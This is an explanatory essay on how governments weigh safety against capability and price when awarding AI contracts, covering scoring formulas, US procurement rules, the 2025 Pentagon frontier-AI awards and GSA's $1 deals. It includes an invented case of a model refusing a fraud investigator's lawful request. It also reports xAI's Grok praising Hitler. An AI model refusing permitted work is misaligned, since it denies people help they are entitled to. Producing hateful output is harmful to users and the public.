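# Awarding government contracts among competing AI developers: how safety is weighed against other criteria

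## How governments choose among AI developers

Governments now buy advanced artificial intelligence through public procurement, the process by which they buy goods and services from outside suppliers. Only a handful of developers can make a serious offer to supply the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Officials choosing among them consider what the models can do, their price and how soon they can be running, and may also consider safety. The decision to give a developer a contract, or a share of one, is called the award. Awards also affect developers' incentives to spend money on safety, since they have reason to spend more if they expect safety to help them win contracts and less if they expect it to hurt their chances.

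In an invented example, a labour ministry wants one AI system to help its caseworkers read claims, draft letters and look up rules. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, submit offers. Alder's model is the most capable and Birch's is the cheapest. Cedar's is the safest, in the sense that testers find it hardest to get dangerous help out of it, and it comes second on both capability and price. The ministry runs a ranked competition in which evaluators mark each offer out of 100 on three published criteria, capability, price and safety. The scoring rule is to multiply each mark by the criterion's weight (its share of the total) and add up the results. The marks are shown below, with the totals under three possible sets of weights.

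| | Capability | Price | Safety | Total at 70/20/10 | Total at 50/40/10 | Total at 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 90 | 60 | 60 | **81** | 75 | 72 |
| Birch | 70 | 95 | 50 | 73 | **78** | 71.5 |
| Cedar | 75 | 70 | 90 | 75.5 | 74.5 | **78** |

Each developer wins once, even though none of the models changes. The weights also affect what a developer should work on next. At 50/40/10, ten more marks on price add four points to Cedar's total, while ten more marks on safety add one. Cedar would therefore gain by cutting its price even if the money came out of its safety investment (the funds, staff and computing power a developer commits, and the delay it accepts, to make its systems safer).

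### The steps of a purchase

Officials settle much of a purchase when they define what they need, before any developer makes an offer. For most US federal purchases outside intelligence agencies and national security systems, the main guidance is the White House Office of Management and Budget's memo *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). Under the memo, an agency convenes a team with varied expertise, lists the likely risks and makes a first judgment on whether the use is "high-impact". A use is high-impact when the system's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, their access to public services or their lives. The label would apply if the labour ministry let its system recommend who gets benefits. Officials then research the market, where practicable by watching the products work in realistic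 conditions.

Next the ministry publishes its call for offers, known in the US as a solicitation. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US rulebook for federal purchases, the agency must state in the solicitation every factor that will affect the award and their relative importance. It does not have to disclose its rating method. Cedar would therefore learn that price counts for more than safety, but not necessarily that it counts for four times as much.

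Agencies mostly choose their own criteria. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.304 Evaluation factors and significant subfactors* (2026) requires the criteria to reflect what matters most in the purchase and to allow a meaningful comparison between offers. Beyond a few such requirements, officials have broad discretion, so an agency can give safety a large weight or leave it out. If it includes safety, a criterion that every developer can meet with the same general assurances would not allow a meaningful comparison. The vendor practices that OMB suggests as criteria include well-defined interfaces, thorough documentation, open-source licences and transparent pricing. They are meant to promote competition and keep costs down, and none is aimed at serious harm. OMB's guidance addresses harm elsewhere, mainly through the minimum risk-management practices that contracts for high-impact uses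 must secure.

Evaluators then read the offers, test the systems as far as practicable, and send a report to the selecting official, who makes the award. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, this official must ensure that evaluators judge offers solely on the published factors and must pick the best value for the government. The official must also consider the recommendations of any advisory panel but may disagree with them.

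According to George Mason University's *The Revolutionary Overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026), a rewrite of the rules on negotiated purchases gives contracting officers more discretion over their exchanges with bidders. They no longer have to hold discussions with every developer still in contention, and they can treat a live demonstration as a separate evaluation factor. The rewrite is unfinished, and in June OMB (2026) announced a first set of formally proposed rules, with two more to follow.

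Losing bidders can challenge the award. In the United States, many go to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), an arm of Congress, which reported that it decided every case in fiscal year 2026 within 100 days and that agencies fully implemented its recommendations. Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that bidders filed 1,587 cases across federal purchases of every sort. GAO decided 412 on the merits and upheld 43 of them, about 10%, the lowest rate in annual reports going back to 2001. But the challenger got some relief in about half of all cases, usually because the agency chose to correct something before GAO ruled. The most common grounds for upholding a challenge included an unreasonable technical evaluation and a flawed selection decision, so an official who scores a bidder higher for safety needs a written record that can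 withstand a challenge.

After awarding a contract, the government still has to check how well the system performs. This matters more for AI than for products like furniture, because the model in use months later may not be the one the government tested. OMB requires contract terms that let the agency monitor the system regularly. The agency must use its own test data for independent evaluations, and the vendor should not have access to that data. OMB also encourages agencies to require that vendors meet performance standards before deploying a new version.

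Governments often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?*, which draws on interviews with 18 city employees in seven US cities, found that the cities' AI acquisitions often bypassed that process. At the federal level, Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, explained in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that many agencies get AI as an add-on to software they already license, under the terms of the existing deal. An agency that does this never ranks competing developers. The Defense Department used other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules, for its 2025 awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

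### Three meanings of "safety"

Alder, Birch and Cedar would all tell the ministry that their systems are safe, and all three could be telling the truth but mean different things by "safe".

Agencies that ask for safety might mean that the model does not cause serious harm or help anyone else cause it. Testers can probe this by checking whether the model will coach a stranger through making a nerve agent or break into computers unrelated to its task. Or agencies might mean that the developer's practices are sound: it tests models before release, guards them against theft, reports incidents and withholds models that fail. A buyer should care about practices even if the current model passes every test, because a contract lasting several years will cover models that don't exist yet. Safety performance, as an agency might score it, covers both the models and the practices, as shown by tests,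 audits and incident records concerned with serious harm.

Safety can also mean, in a more everyday sense, that the system does what the buyer needs when the buyer needs it. OMB calls this "fit for purpose". A benefits system that invents a rule, or goes down on the day payments are due, is unsafe in this sense.

One improvement often serves all of these aims. Careful testing before release, for example, catches both invented rules and dangerous answers. But the aims can conflict when a model refuses a request. Suppose a fraud investigator at the ministry asks how forgers alter identity documents, and Cedar's model declines because the question looks like one a forger would ask. Refusals are one kind of safeguard, along with the filters, monitoring and usage rules that a developer uses to limit what its models do. This one worked as Cedar designed it, but the investigator did not get the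 help she needed. If the ministry has a single criterion called "safe and reliable", the refusal counts both for and against Cedar. Depending on how the evaluators mark the refusal, Cedar might raise its score by removing the safeguard.

Some of this conflict comes from errors by Cedar's filter, which does not distinguish investigators from forgers. Cedar could improve the filter, or loosen it for verified staff accounts, without giving up much protection. Neither change would resolve cases where the developer understands the request and accepts that it is lawful, but has decided that its model should not help.

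In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of Defense, issued a strategy memo telling officials to use AI models free of usage-policy limits that could interfere with lawful military work. He also ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the developer's own rules. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reads the memo as covering the technical safeguards inside models as well as the contract terms. On that reading, the department does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful military request because of its developer's safety policy. The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for use across the government, has proposed a draft clause for civilian purchases that would likewise bar refusals based on a contractor's discretionary policies.

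The department's position has some merit, since a commander whose software stops working in the middle of an operation also has a safety problem. But it also lets an official ask for "safer" AI and reward the developer with the fewest safeguards. An agency that wants developers to spend more on preventing serious harm needs to score harm prevention separately from fitness for purpose, and to state in the call for proposals which refusals it will count as failures.

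### Buying power as a substitute for law

A ministry can introduce a criterion by putting it in its next call for bids, whereas a legislature has to pass a statute before it can require anything of a developer. A developer who dislikes the ministry's criterion can decline to bid. In the invented case, suppose the contract would bring Cedar a profit of $12 million, and better safety results would raise its chance of winning from one in three to one in two. Those results would be worth $2 million in expected profit to Cedar. If the ministry gave safety no weight, they would add nothing to Cedar's expected profit from this customer.

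The larger hope is that contract requirements will also change what developers do for other customers. A developer that changes its model or its testing for one big customer may well keep the change for everyone else, since running two operations is expensive. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes the Defense Department as the federal government's biggest technology buyer, whose contract requirements can become de facto rules well beyond military systems. *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* (Sarkesian and Doty, 2021) had already urged federal officials to use procurement as a lever. Purchase requirements can also take effect earlier than some legal controls. A legal review of a new weapon assesses whether a military may use it, but Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* points out that purchase requirements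 can influence the design before anyone deploys it.

These are mostly claims about what buying power could do, but the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies in the United States, is a modest example of its actual effect. The coalition wanted vendors to fill in a fact sheet on each AI system, covering details such as its training data and how the vendor updates it. Members who asked on their own struggled, but according to Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse*, they did better once they acted together and shared the completed sheets. Disclosure alone doesn't make models safer, but the example suggests that large buyers can get things from vendors that small buyers can't.

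Governments could use their buying power to reward safeguards, but they can also use it to remove them, as "any lawful use" terms show. Purchasing rules can also be weak. In December 2025, OMB issued another memo, which used such rules to push vendors towards models free of bias. Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

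Tillipman objects to what she calls regulation by contract. A contract binds only the parties who sign it, and they can agree to it or rewrite it without the public deliberation that a statute gets. Enforcement also comes late, because under ordinary federal contracts a company that thinks the government has broken the terms must typically keep working and seek a remedy afterwards, usually money. The company may have a right to terminate, but by then the disputed use has already happened. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Castro, 2026) similarly argues that neither executive pressure nor private contract terms should settle questions of domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. A commentary in Lawfare argues that only legislation creates limits that survive a change of supplier or president, because if one developer holds firm on a restriction, the government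 can get unrestricted AI from another.

The usual reply is that purchasing complements law. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue for procurement, along with insurance, auditing and investors' due diligence, because these mechanisms carry their own incentives and enforcement. They concede that market forces alone cannot adequately protect society. This reply is fair but incomplete, and a better one starts with whom the contract restrains.

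The objection is very strong where a contract is supposed to restrain the government, because the government is then both the restrained party and the first interpreter of the restraint, and it can buy from another developer. It is much weaker where the contract restrains the developer. A ministry that has paid for safety tests and incident reports wants to receive them. It can require a right to check them in the contract and can decline to renew if they do not arrive. Nor can a ministry really stay neutral by leaving safety out of its criteria, because it still makes an award and developers can see what won it.

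This reply does not answer the complaint about durability. OMB's 2025 memo on buying AI rescinded and replaced one that was only about six months old, and a later memo could replace it too. Legislatures also repeal statutes, but rarely that quickly. Safety research can take years to show results, so a developer deciding whether to fund it will give less weight to a criterion that may be gone by the next call for offers.

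## Choosing the form of competition

The weights in the labour ministry's scoring rule matter only if the ministry runs a ranked competition, which it doesn't have to do. It could instead hire all three developers, sign a prototype agreement with whichever one impressed it, negotiate with Birch alone, or offer a prize for the best system. This choice can determine whether safety affects who wins at all, however important the officials think it is.

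### The forms open to a buyer

The table below gives the main forms as US agencies use them.

| Form | What the buyer publishes beforehand | Who can challenge the result | How safety can affect who wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranked competition | Every criterion and its relative importance | Losing bidders, at GAO or in court | As a threshold or a scored criterion |
| Framework with several winners | Criteria for joining, and usually less detail for each later order | Losing bidders for a place; for orders, other members, if the order is large enough | At entry, and again with each order |
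| Other transaction agreement | Often just the problem and an outline of how officials will choose | GAO generally declines to review the award itself, and the courts' role is unsettled | If officials choose to consider it |
| Directly negotiated deal | Sometimes nothing until both sides have signed | Rivals who argue that the agency should have held a competition | Through what the buyer insists on in the talks |
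| Prize contest | Rules, tasks, points and prizes | Usually entrants, and only before the organiser's own judges | If the rules give points for it |

A framework is a standing agreement with several suppliers, from whom the buyer orders as needs arise. The usual US version is the indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, which fixes the terms and a maximum but not how much the government will buy. Most of the money is awarded through the orders. If the ministry tested all three developers for safety on entry and then let each local office order from whichever it liked, Cedar's extra safety would give it no advantage in winning orders after that.

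Other transaction agreements give officials the most freedom. An agency can award one through a contest as strict as any ranked competition, or it can describe a problem and choose the proposal it prefers. An official could favour Cedar for its safety record without having published a weight for safety. But Cedar can't count on that when deciding whether to fund the tests, and a challenge to an official who ignores safety is unlikely to succeed.

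The Defense Department often finds candidates for these agreements through a commercial solutions opening, a broad call for commercial products in which developers propose what to supply. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Congress first authorised these openings in 2016, and officials used them sparingly for several years. Hegseth has pushed officials to use them more. A March 2025 memo named other transaction agreements and these openings as defaults, and in November 2025 he told officials to prefer streamlined calls like these when buying commercial products and services.

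### How the 2025 defence awards were made

The US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) gave OpenAI an award of up to $200 million in June 2025 and announced awards with the same ceiling for Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. In the July announcement, CDAO (2025) presented the awards as proof that defence buying "can move at the speed of emerging technology".

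The ceilings are much larger than what the government promised to pay. The total would reach $800 million only if CDAO exercised every option, and Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that this was not guaranteed. CDAO initially committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI, about 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, a contract database's entry for the Anthropic agreement, lists the same figure, as does the Google notice reproduced in EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The fourth notice, in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), has identical terms and names a company that is apparently xAI's contracting arm. By the end of March 2026, officials had extended the OpenAI agreement by a year, but HigherGov's *HQ08832590012* still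 put the total committed at $2.0 million.

Press accounts disagree about what form these awards took. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, and DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* described indefinite-quantity contracts. Either would imply a framework, with more competition to come. The official notices, which are better evidence, instead describe fixed-amount prototype other transaction agreements, and Anthropic described its own award in much the same way.

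Federal records list the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements as competed, but give the number of bidders as "Not Applicable" for both. The most likely call for offers is CDAO's *Frontier AI Strategic Focus Area*, although CDAO did not mention it when announcing the awards. From 1 May 2025, CDAO invited developers to send a five-minute video pitch to Tradewinds, its online marketplace, and planned to make awards on a rolling basis from the same month. It expected to award about $50 million that fiscal year, which is more than enough for four first payments of $2 million but seems far too little for four $200 million agreements in full.

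In the call, CDAO said it might prefer companies whose products already ran on government networks, but it did not say that safety could help a developer win. It asked for guardrails, monitoring and risk-management tools as separate products it might buy, not as criteria for comparing models.

CDAO's *Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace Announcement* (2025) sets out the marketplace's own scoring rule. This version took effect in September 2025, so an earlier one, which may have differed, applied to the July awards. A panel with members from government, industry and universities rates each video on how well the pitch defines the problem (15%), how the product would speed up the department's work (40%), how far it improves on what the department already has (35%), and the business model (10%). None of these criteria concerns serious harm. The closest is an instruction, under the 40% criterion,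 to explain how the developer manages technical risks and reliance on other products. Cedar could spend one of its five minutes on safety results, but it would probably score better by using that minute to discuss the mission.

The selecting official then rates the product "awardable" or not. Any defence office can negotiate a contract for an awardable product without further competition. A developer that fails gets comments and can try again. The official therefore judges each pitch against a standard rather than against other pitches.

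If the four agreements came through this route, they were legally competitive but not a ranked competition. CDAO could still have ranked the four privately, or against companies it turned down, but it has published no such ranking. A scoring rule that found real differences among the four developers would probably not have led to identical ceilings and first payments.

### What CDAO checked before it signed

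DefenseScoop asked CDAO how it had vetted the models for safety before making the awards. A defence official replied that the department would assess the opportunities and risks "as part of" the prototyping work and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official declined to elaborate. The only assessment clearly described in the reply comes after the award, though the reply does not rule out earlier testing.

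Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first head of one of the offices that became CDAO, told DefenseScoop that the official had missed an easy chance to say that the government would work closely with the companies on testing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told the publication she doubted that there had been time for proper testing and risk assessment, which she said typically take significantly longer than these awards did. If OpenAI was selected through the May call, 46 days passed between the call's opening and the start of its agreement. CDAO could have relied on earlier work, since a US government institute had tested some OpenAI and Anthropic models before their release, but CDAO did not mention any such testing in its reply.

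Waiting to test is defensible for a prototype. The department was paying $2 million to find out what the models could do, and some risks only become apparent in the setting where people will use the model. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts don't need prior testing, but argued that these did because the department meant them for critical national security problems. Who is right matters less for developers' incentives, because a test that comes after the award can't affect who gets it.

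The xAI award is the hardest to reconcile with any serious safety check. Days before the July announcement, xAI's chatbot Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf attributed this to a change xAI staff had made to the model's standing instructions, which makes it evidence about the developer's practices as well as its model. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth asking how xAI came to receive its award and what the department was doing about Grok's record of false and offensive output. She had to ask because an other transaction agreement doesn't produce the public explanation that a ranked competition might.

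Much of what is now public about the agreements comes from more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Its article on them, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, includes no ranking of offers, but it shows that the agreements included safety as work to be done. All four companies agreed to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", to join simulated scenarios with the department, and to brief it on how their models perform. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible use.

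These duties may be useful, but they apply equally to careful and careless developers. Khlaaf also objected that the duties leave companies to report on the risks of their own products, which she called a conflict of interest. She would prefer that the public rely on independent assessment.

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reported that one version of OpenAI's expanded agreement called for national security models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that version as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft and removed it when the company objected. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon had asked a developer it had already chosen for weaker safeguards, and the public learned about the negotiation only through a court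 case.

### More suppliers for the classified networks

Early in 2026 the department sought to extend the prototype agreements to its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign without contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In response, the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, but a federal judge overturned the designation in August. The other three companies reached agreements. OpenAI signed on 27 February, in a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". OpenAI wrote in *Our agreement with the Department of War* that it hoped the framework would create a pathway for other developers.

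In May 2026 the department announced classified-network agreements with seven firms, and it then added Oracle without displacing any of them. A ranked competition limits the number of winners. Without such a limit, the department gets more suppliers, but no firm has to be safer than another to be included. The one developer known to have lost its place in the expansion lost it in a dispute over contract terms, after insisting on more restrictions than the department would accept.

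### Civilian offers at a dollar or less

Civilian agencies got many of the same models through deals that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates directly under a programme called OneGov. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year. GSA (2025) then announced Claude for $1 for all three branches of government, and Google offered Gemini for $0.47.

In MeriTalk's *GSA Expands OneGov Offerings With OpenAI's ChatGPT*, Laura Stanton, who then ran GSA's buying arm, said GSA made these deals because agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase. By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. GSA puts the savings at $1.4 billion. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026), a commentary site's history of the deals,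 notes that this is GSA's own unaudited calculation against list prices.

GSA negotiated with each company separately and invited others to come forward, so no developer had to outperform another on any criterion. The agencies still had to choose which tools to order, but price was little help because each tool cost a dollar or less.

A GSA official said the OneGov prices would "eventually increase", and they have. OpenAI's offer ended on 30 September 2026, and agencies now pay half the usual rate for what they use, with no minimum spend (FedScoop, *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*). Anthropic kept its offer open for another month (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*), then moved to a similar arrangement with a 40% discount (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

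Suppose that serving the labour ministry costs $3 million a year. Birch offers its system for $1 and absorbs the loss. Cedar has $3 million to spare and can either match the offer or pay for another round of safety tests. Only matching the offer would put its model on caseworkers' screens. By the end of the year, the staff know Birch's system and have built their templates around it. If switching would cost the ministry $1 million, Birch can charge up to that much more than an equally good rival and still keep the account. So a giveaway rewards developers who can afford to lose money for a year, and the money may come out of safety investment.

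A free trial gives agencies some evidence of whether a system is safe in the everyday sense of being fit for purpose. But caseworkers are unlikely to discover whether it would help someone build a weapon, because hardly any of them will ask it to.

### A contest that ranked its entrants

A few weeks after the July awards, another part of the Defense Department finished a two-year contest in which everyone could see why the winners had won. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research, ran the contest, called the AI Cyber Challenge. Entrants built systems to find and repair software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real open-source programs, so it knew which ones the systems should find.

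Seven teams won $2 million each in the semifinal and went on to the final in August 2025. Under the final's rules, finding a flaw earned up to 2 points and repairing one earned up to 6. Slow answers earned less, and inaccurate submissions cut a team's score. Before those adjustments, a team that found 20 flaws and repaired 5 would have 70 points, and one that found 10 and repaired them all would have 80. Teams could work this out in advance and see that repair deserved most of their effort. Team Atlanta came first and won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million and Theori won $1.5 million.

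The first prize was twice what CDAO initially committed to each of its four developers, and DARPA paid it for measured results. A prize of this kind couldn't simply replace the July awards, because DARPA was paying for research and did not need the winner to run a service for the armed forces afterwards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave entrants access to their models but did not compete. The prize was also small for companies of that size. OpenAI had reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, according to Breaking Defense, so $4 million was about 0.04% of a year's sales. A government that wanted to influence such a company through a ranking would have to offer a larger reward, as South Korea has done by using elimination rounds to choose the builders of its national AI models.

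### The case for equal awards, and what they cost

CDAO had good reasons to treat its four developers alike. It wanted to start quickly, and a full ranked competition takes months and invites protests. It also avoided depending on one company. *Government Technology Procurement Enters A New Era Of Strategic Transformation*, an analysis by the consultancy Forrester, praised the awards as a portfolio that lets the department draw on the strengths of different platforms and avoid lock-in from the outset. Models also overtake one another every few months, so a single winner chosen in July might not have been the best choice by December. And if officials can't yet measure safety well, ranking developers on it could reward luck.

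Avoiding lock-in by keeping several interchangeable suppliers protects the department from a developer that raises its prices, but it also lets the department bypass a developer that refuses to drop a restriction, as the Lawfare commentary pointed out. When Anthropic refused in 2026, three companies were already building prototypes under the same kind of agreement.

Equal treatment also means that a developer gains nothing by being safer than it needs to be to qualify. Suppose CDAO plans to place $200 million of further orders among its four developers. If it splits the money equally, each gets $50 million regardless of how its models do on safety tests. If it ranks the developers for each order and gives safety significant weight, one with better results might raise its share from 25% to 35%. That would bring in another $20 million, or $4 million in profit at a 20% margin, so the developer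 could sensibly spend up to $4 million on safety to get it.

This suggests the equal start was not the main problem. CDAO could have signed the same four agreements, paid each company the same $2 million, tested the models during the prototype period, and awarded the later orders based on the results. It would have kept all four suppliers and moved nearly as fast. Testing only after the award would then have been much easier to defend, because most of the money would still have been at stake. The department may have done some of this out of public view, but the reward could not have influenced developers who didn't know about it.

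The department also has the means to tell developers what it wants. In October 2026 it issued standard wording for solicitations and contracts that cover large language models. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, officials must apply the administration's principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a notice of an apparent violation. Officials may also ask about a model's safeguards and evaluations, depending on its intended use and risk, but are not required to.

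## Setting the criteria: safety as a threshold, a weight or a price adjustment

CDAO could have used the prototype period to test its four developers and then ranked them on the results, but it would first have had to decide how the results would count toward the award. A buyer can reject any offer below a safety threshold, give safety a weight in the total score, or put a money value on safety and adjust each developer's price by that amount before comparing offers. For now, we assume that evaluators can give each model a safety mark out of 100 that everyone trusts, which is a large assumption.

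| Method | Formula | What one more point of safety is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Consider an offer only if its safety mark is at or above the minimum, then rank on everything else | Nothing, unless it lifts the offer to the minimum |
| Weighted score | Total = capability weight × capability mark + safety weight × safety mark + price weight × price mark; the highest total wins | The safety weight, in points of the total |
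| Price adjustment | Adjusted price = bid − (sum per point × points above a baseline); the lowest adjusted price wins | A fixed sum of money |

The adjusted price is used only to compare offers, and the government still pays the winner its original bid price. The US Defense Department's *Source Selection Procedures* (2022) includes a version called Value Adjusted Total Evaluated Price. The buyer sets a minimum and a higher target for some feature, announces what it would pay for performance between the two, and adjusts each bid accordingly.

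### One purchase, scored three ways

Suppose a ministry wants a model for its cyber-defence staff and receives offers from developers A, B and C. The weights below are listed in the order capability, safety, price.

| | Capability | Safety | Price | Total at 60/10/30 | Total at 45/30/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 55 | 80 | **84.7** | 77.9 |
| B | 84 | 85 | 75 | 81.4 | **82.05** |
| C | 78 | 92 | 70 | 77.0 | 80.2 |

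A wins when safety has 10% of the total weight, and B wins when it has 30%. If capability always has twice the weight of price, the winner changes from A to B when safety reaches about 19% of the total, and from B to C at about 45%. With these marks, a safety weight of 15% would produce the same winner as leaving safety out, even though it would look substantial in the call for offers.

A safety threshold of 60 eliminates A, and B wins under either set of weights. But the threshold doesn't reward B for scoring above 60. Under the 60/10/30 weights, B's safety mark could fall from 85 to 60 and B would still beat C, by 78.9 to 77.0. Under 45/30/25, B would lose to C if its safety mark fell by just seven points.

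The threshold has the most effect on A, whose safety mark is five points short. At 60/10/30, A would win the contract by raising its mark to 60 and would have little reason to go higher. At 45/30/25, reaching 60 isn't enough, and A would need a mark of 69 to overtake B.

There is still a good case for a threshold, because a weighted score lets a developer make up for any safety failing with more capability or a lower price. A ministry may reasonably decide that no discount makes up for a model that helps people build weapons. It can set a threshold for failings of that kind and use a weight to score safety above it. The two work well together because developers below the threshold have to improve to qualify, and those above it can still raise their score by improving further.

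To use a price adjustment, the ministry needs the actual bid prices. Say A bids $15 million, B $16 million and C $17.14 million, and the ministry subtracts $100,000 from each bid for every point the developer scores above 50 on capability and on safety. The adjusted prices are $10.3 million for A, $9.1 million for B and $10.14 million for C. B wins and is paid the $16 million it bid. Each extra safety point lowers a developer's adjusted price by $100,000, which the developer can compare with the cost of earning that point.

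Officials may not like putting a dollar figure on safety. But a weighted score contains one too, and it's just harder to see. Under a common formula, an offer's price mark is 100 × the lowest bid ÷ its own bid. One more point of safety is then worth about as much to a developer as a price cut of

(safety weight ÷ price weight) × (own bid)² ÷ (100 × lowest bid).

If the lowest bid is $12 million, a point of safety is worth about $71,000 to B with weights of 60/10/30 and about $256,000 with weights of 45/30/25. An official who sets the weights is in effect choosing this dollar value, even if they would hesitate to write it down.

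### How a losing bidder can change the winner

The formula includes the lowest bid, so the value of safety depends partly on another developer's price. The price marks of 80, 75 and 70 in the example imply a fourth developer, D, which bids $12 million for a weak model that scores 50 on capability and 40 on safety. D has no chance of winning. But suppose the weights are 60/20/20.

| | Total if D bids $12 million | Total if D stays out |
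|---|---|---|
| A | 82.2 | **86.2** |
| B | **82.4** | 86.15 |
| C | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| D | 58 | – |

B leads A by 1.2 points on capability and safety combined. If D doesn't bid, A has the lowest bid and scores 100 for price against B's 93.75. That gap is worth 1.25 points of the total, so A narrowly wins. If D bids, A's and B's price scores fall to 80 and 75, A's lead on price shrinks to 1 point of the total, and B wins, even though neither A nor B has changed its offer.

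The problem isn't confined to close contests like this one. At 45/30/25, D's withdrawal would cut the value of a safety point to B from about $256,000 to about $205,000, and B has to decide how much to spend on safety before it knows who else will bid. A company friendly to B could also abuse the formula by submitting a low-priced offer that has no chance of winning.

If this formula is combined with a safety threshold, the winner can also depend on when evaluators calculate the price marks. A minimum safety mark of 50 would exclude D but not A. B wins if evaluators calculate the price marks before removing D, and A wins if they do it afterwards. A call for offers should at least fix the order of these steps. It is better to score price on a fixed scale, for example one mark for every $200,000 below a published ceiling. Price adjustments avoid the problem because no developer's adjusted price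 depends on another's bid.

### Why a buyer might understate the value of safety

A buyer can have a sound commercial reason to announce a weight for safety that differs from what it believes safety is worth. The economist Yeon-Koo Che explained the reason in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). In his model, suppliers compete on quality and price. Each knows its own costs but the buyer does not, and the buyer announces in advance how it will score the offers. If the buyer scores quality at its true value, the winner supplies the efficient amount, adding quality until a further unit would cost more than it is worth. But a supplier with low costs only has to beat the next-best offer, so it keeps its cost advantage as profit, and that advantage grows with the amount of quality the rule rewards.

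Suppose the labour ministry values each extra point of safety at $100,000, and Cedar and Birch are equal in everything else. Adding *q* points costs Cedar $1,000 × *q*² and costs Birch twice that. If the ministry announces the full $100,000 as the value of a point, Cedar does best by adding 50 points, at a cost of $2.5 million. Birch would add 25, and if it charged only what they cost, its offer would leave the ministry $1.25 million better off. Cedar only has to match that, so it can charge $3.75 million for its 50 points, for a profit of $1.25 million.

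If the ministry instead announces $80,000 per point, Cedar adds only 40 points, and competition from Birch limits Cedar's charge to $2.4 million. The ministry loses ten points that it valued at $1 million but pays $1.35 million less, so it is $350,000 better off. It would do best by announcing about $67,000, two-thirds of its true value, and getting about 33 points.

This gives a cost-conscious agency a respectable reason to underweight safety, but I don't think it carries over easily to advanced AI.

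The ministry's $100,000 covers only the benefits to the ministry. If Cedar sells the same model to everyone, a safer version also protects people outside the contract. If that protection is worth another $50,000 a point, the true value is $150,000, and the best figure to announce is two-thirds of that, or $100,000. In that case, the ministry should announce at least the full amount that safety is worth to it.

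Understating the value of safety works only if developers believe the ministry will stick to its rule. Once the offers are in, the ministry would rather choose by its real preferences, and developers who expect this will bid to suit those preferences. Che found that a buyer who can't commit in advance can use only a rule that matches its true valuation. Publishing exact weights is one way to commit, but US agencies often don't publish them.

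### What the US acquisition rules allow

The usual US approach when quality matters is the trade-off method, in which the selecting official compares the offers and decides whether a better one justifies a higher price. To choose B over A, the official would have to decide that 30 more points of safety justify paying an extra $1 million and accepting 8 fewer points of capability, and record why. The Defense Department's procedures prohibit numerical weights, so its bidders can't calculate how much another point of safety would help them.

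Under *Subpart 15.3* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials must evaluate price or cost in every selection, with a narrow exception.

The 2025 rewrite of these rules kept the trade-off method and added more alternatives to it. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 15*, Jeffrey Koses (2025), GSA's senior procurement executive, told the agency's buyers to follow the new text from 3 November 2025. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, reports that nearly all federal agencies have adopted the interim texts. The formal proposal appeared on 18 September 2026 and is open for comment until 19 October.

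Under one of the older methods the rewrite kept, the contract goes to the lowest-priced offer that is technically acceptable, so safety can count only as a threshold. With a minimum safety mark of 60, B would win at $16 million, and C's mark of 92 would give it no advantage.

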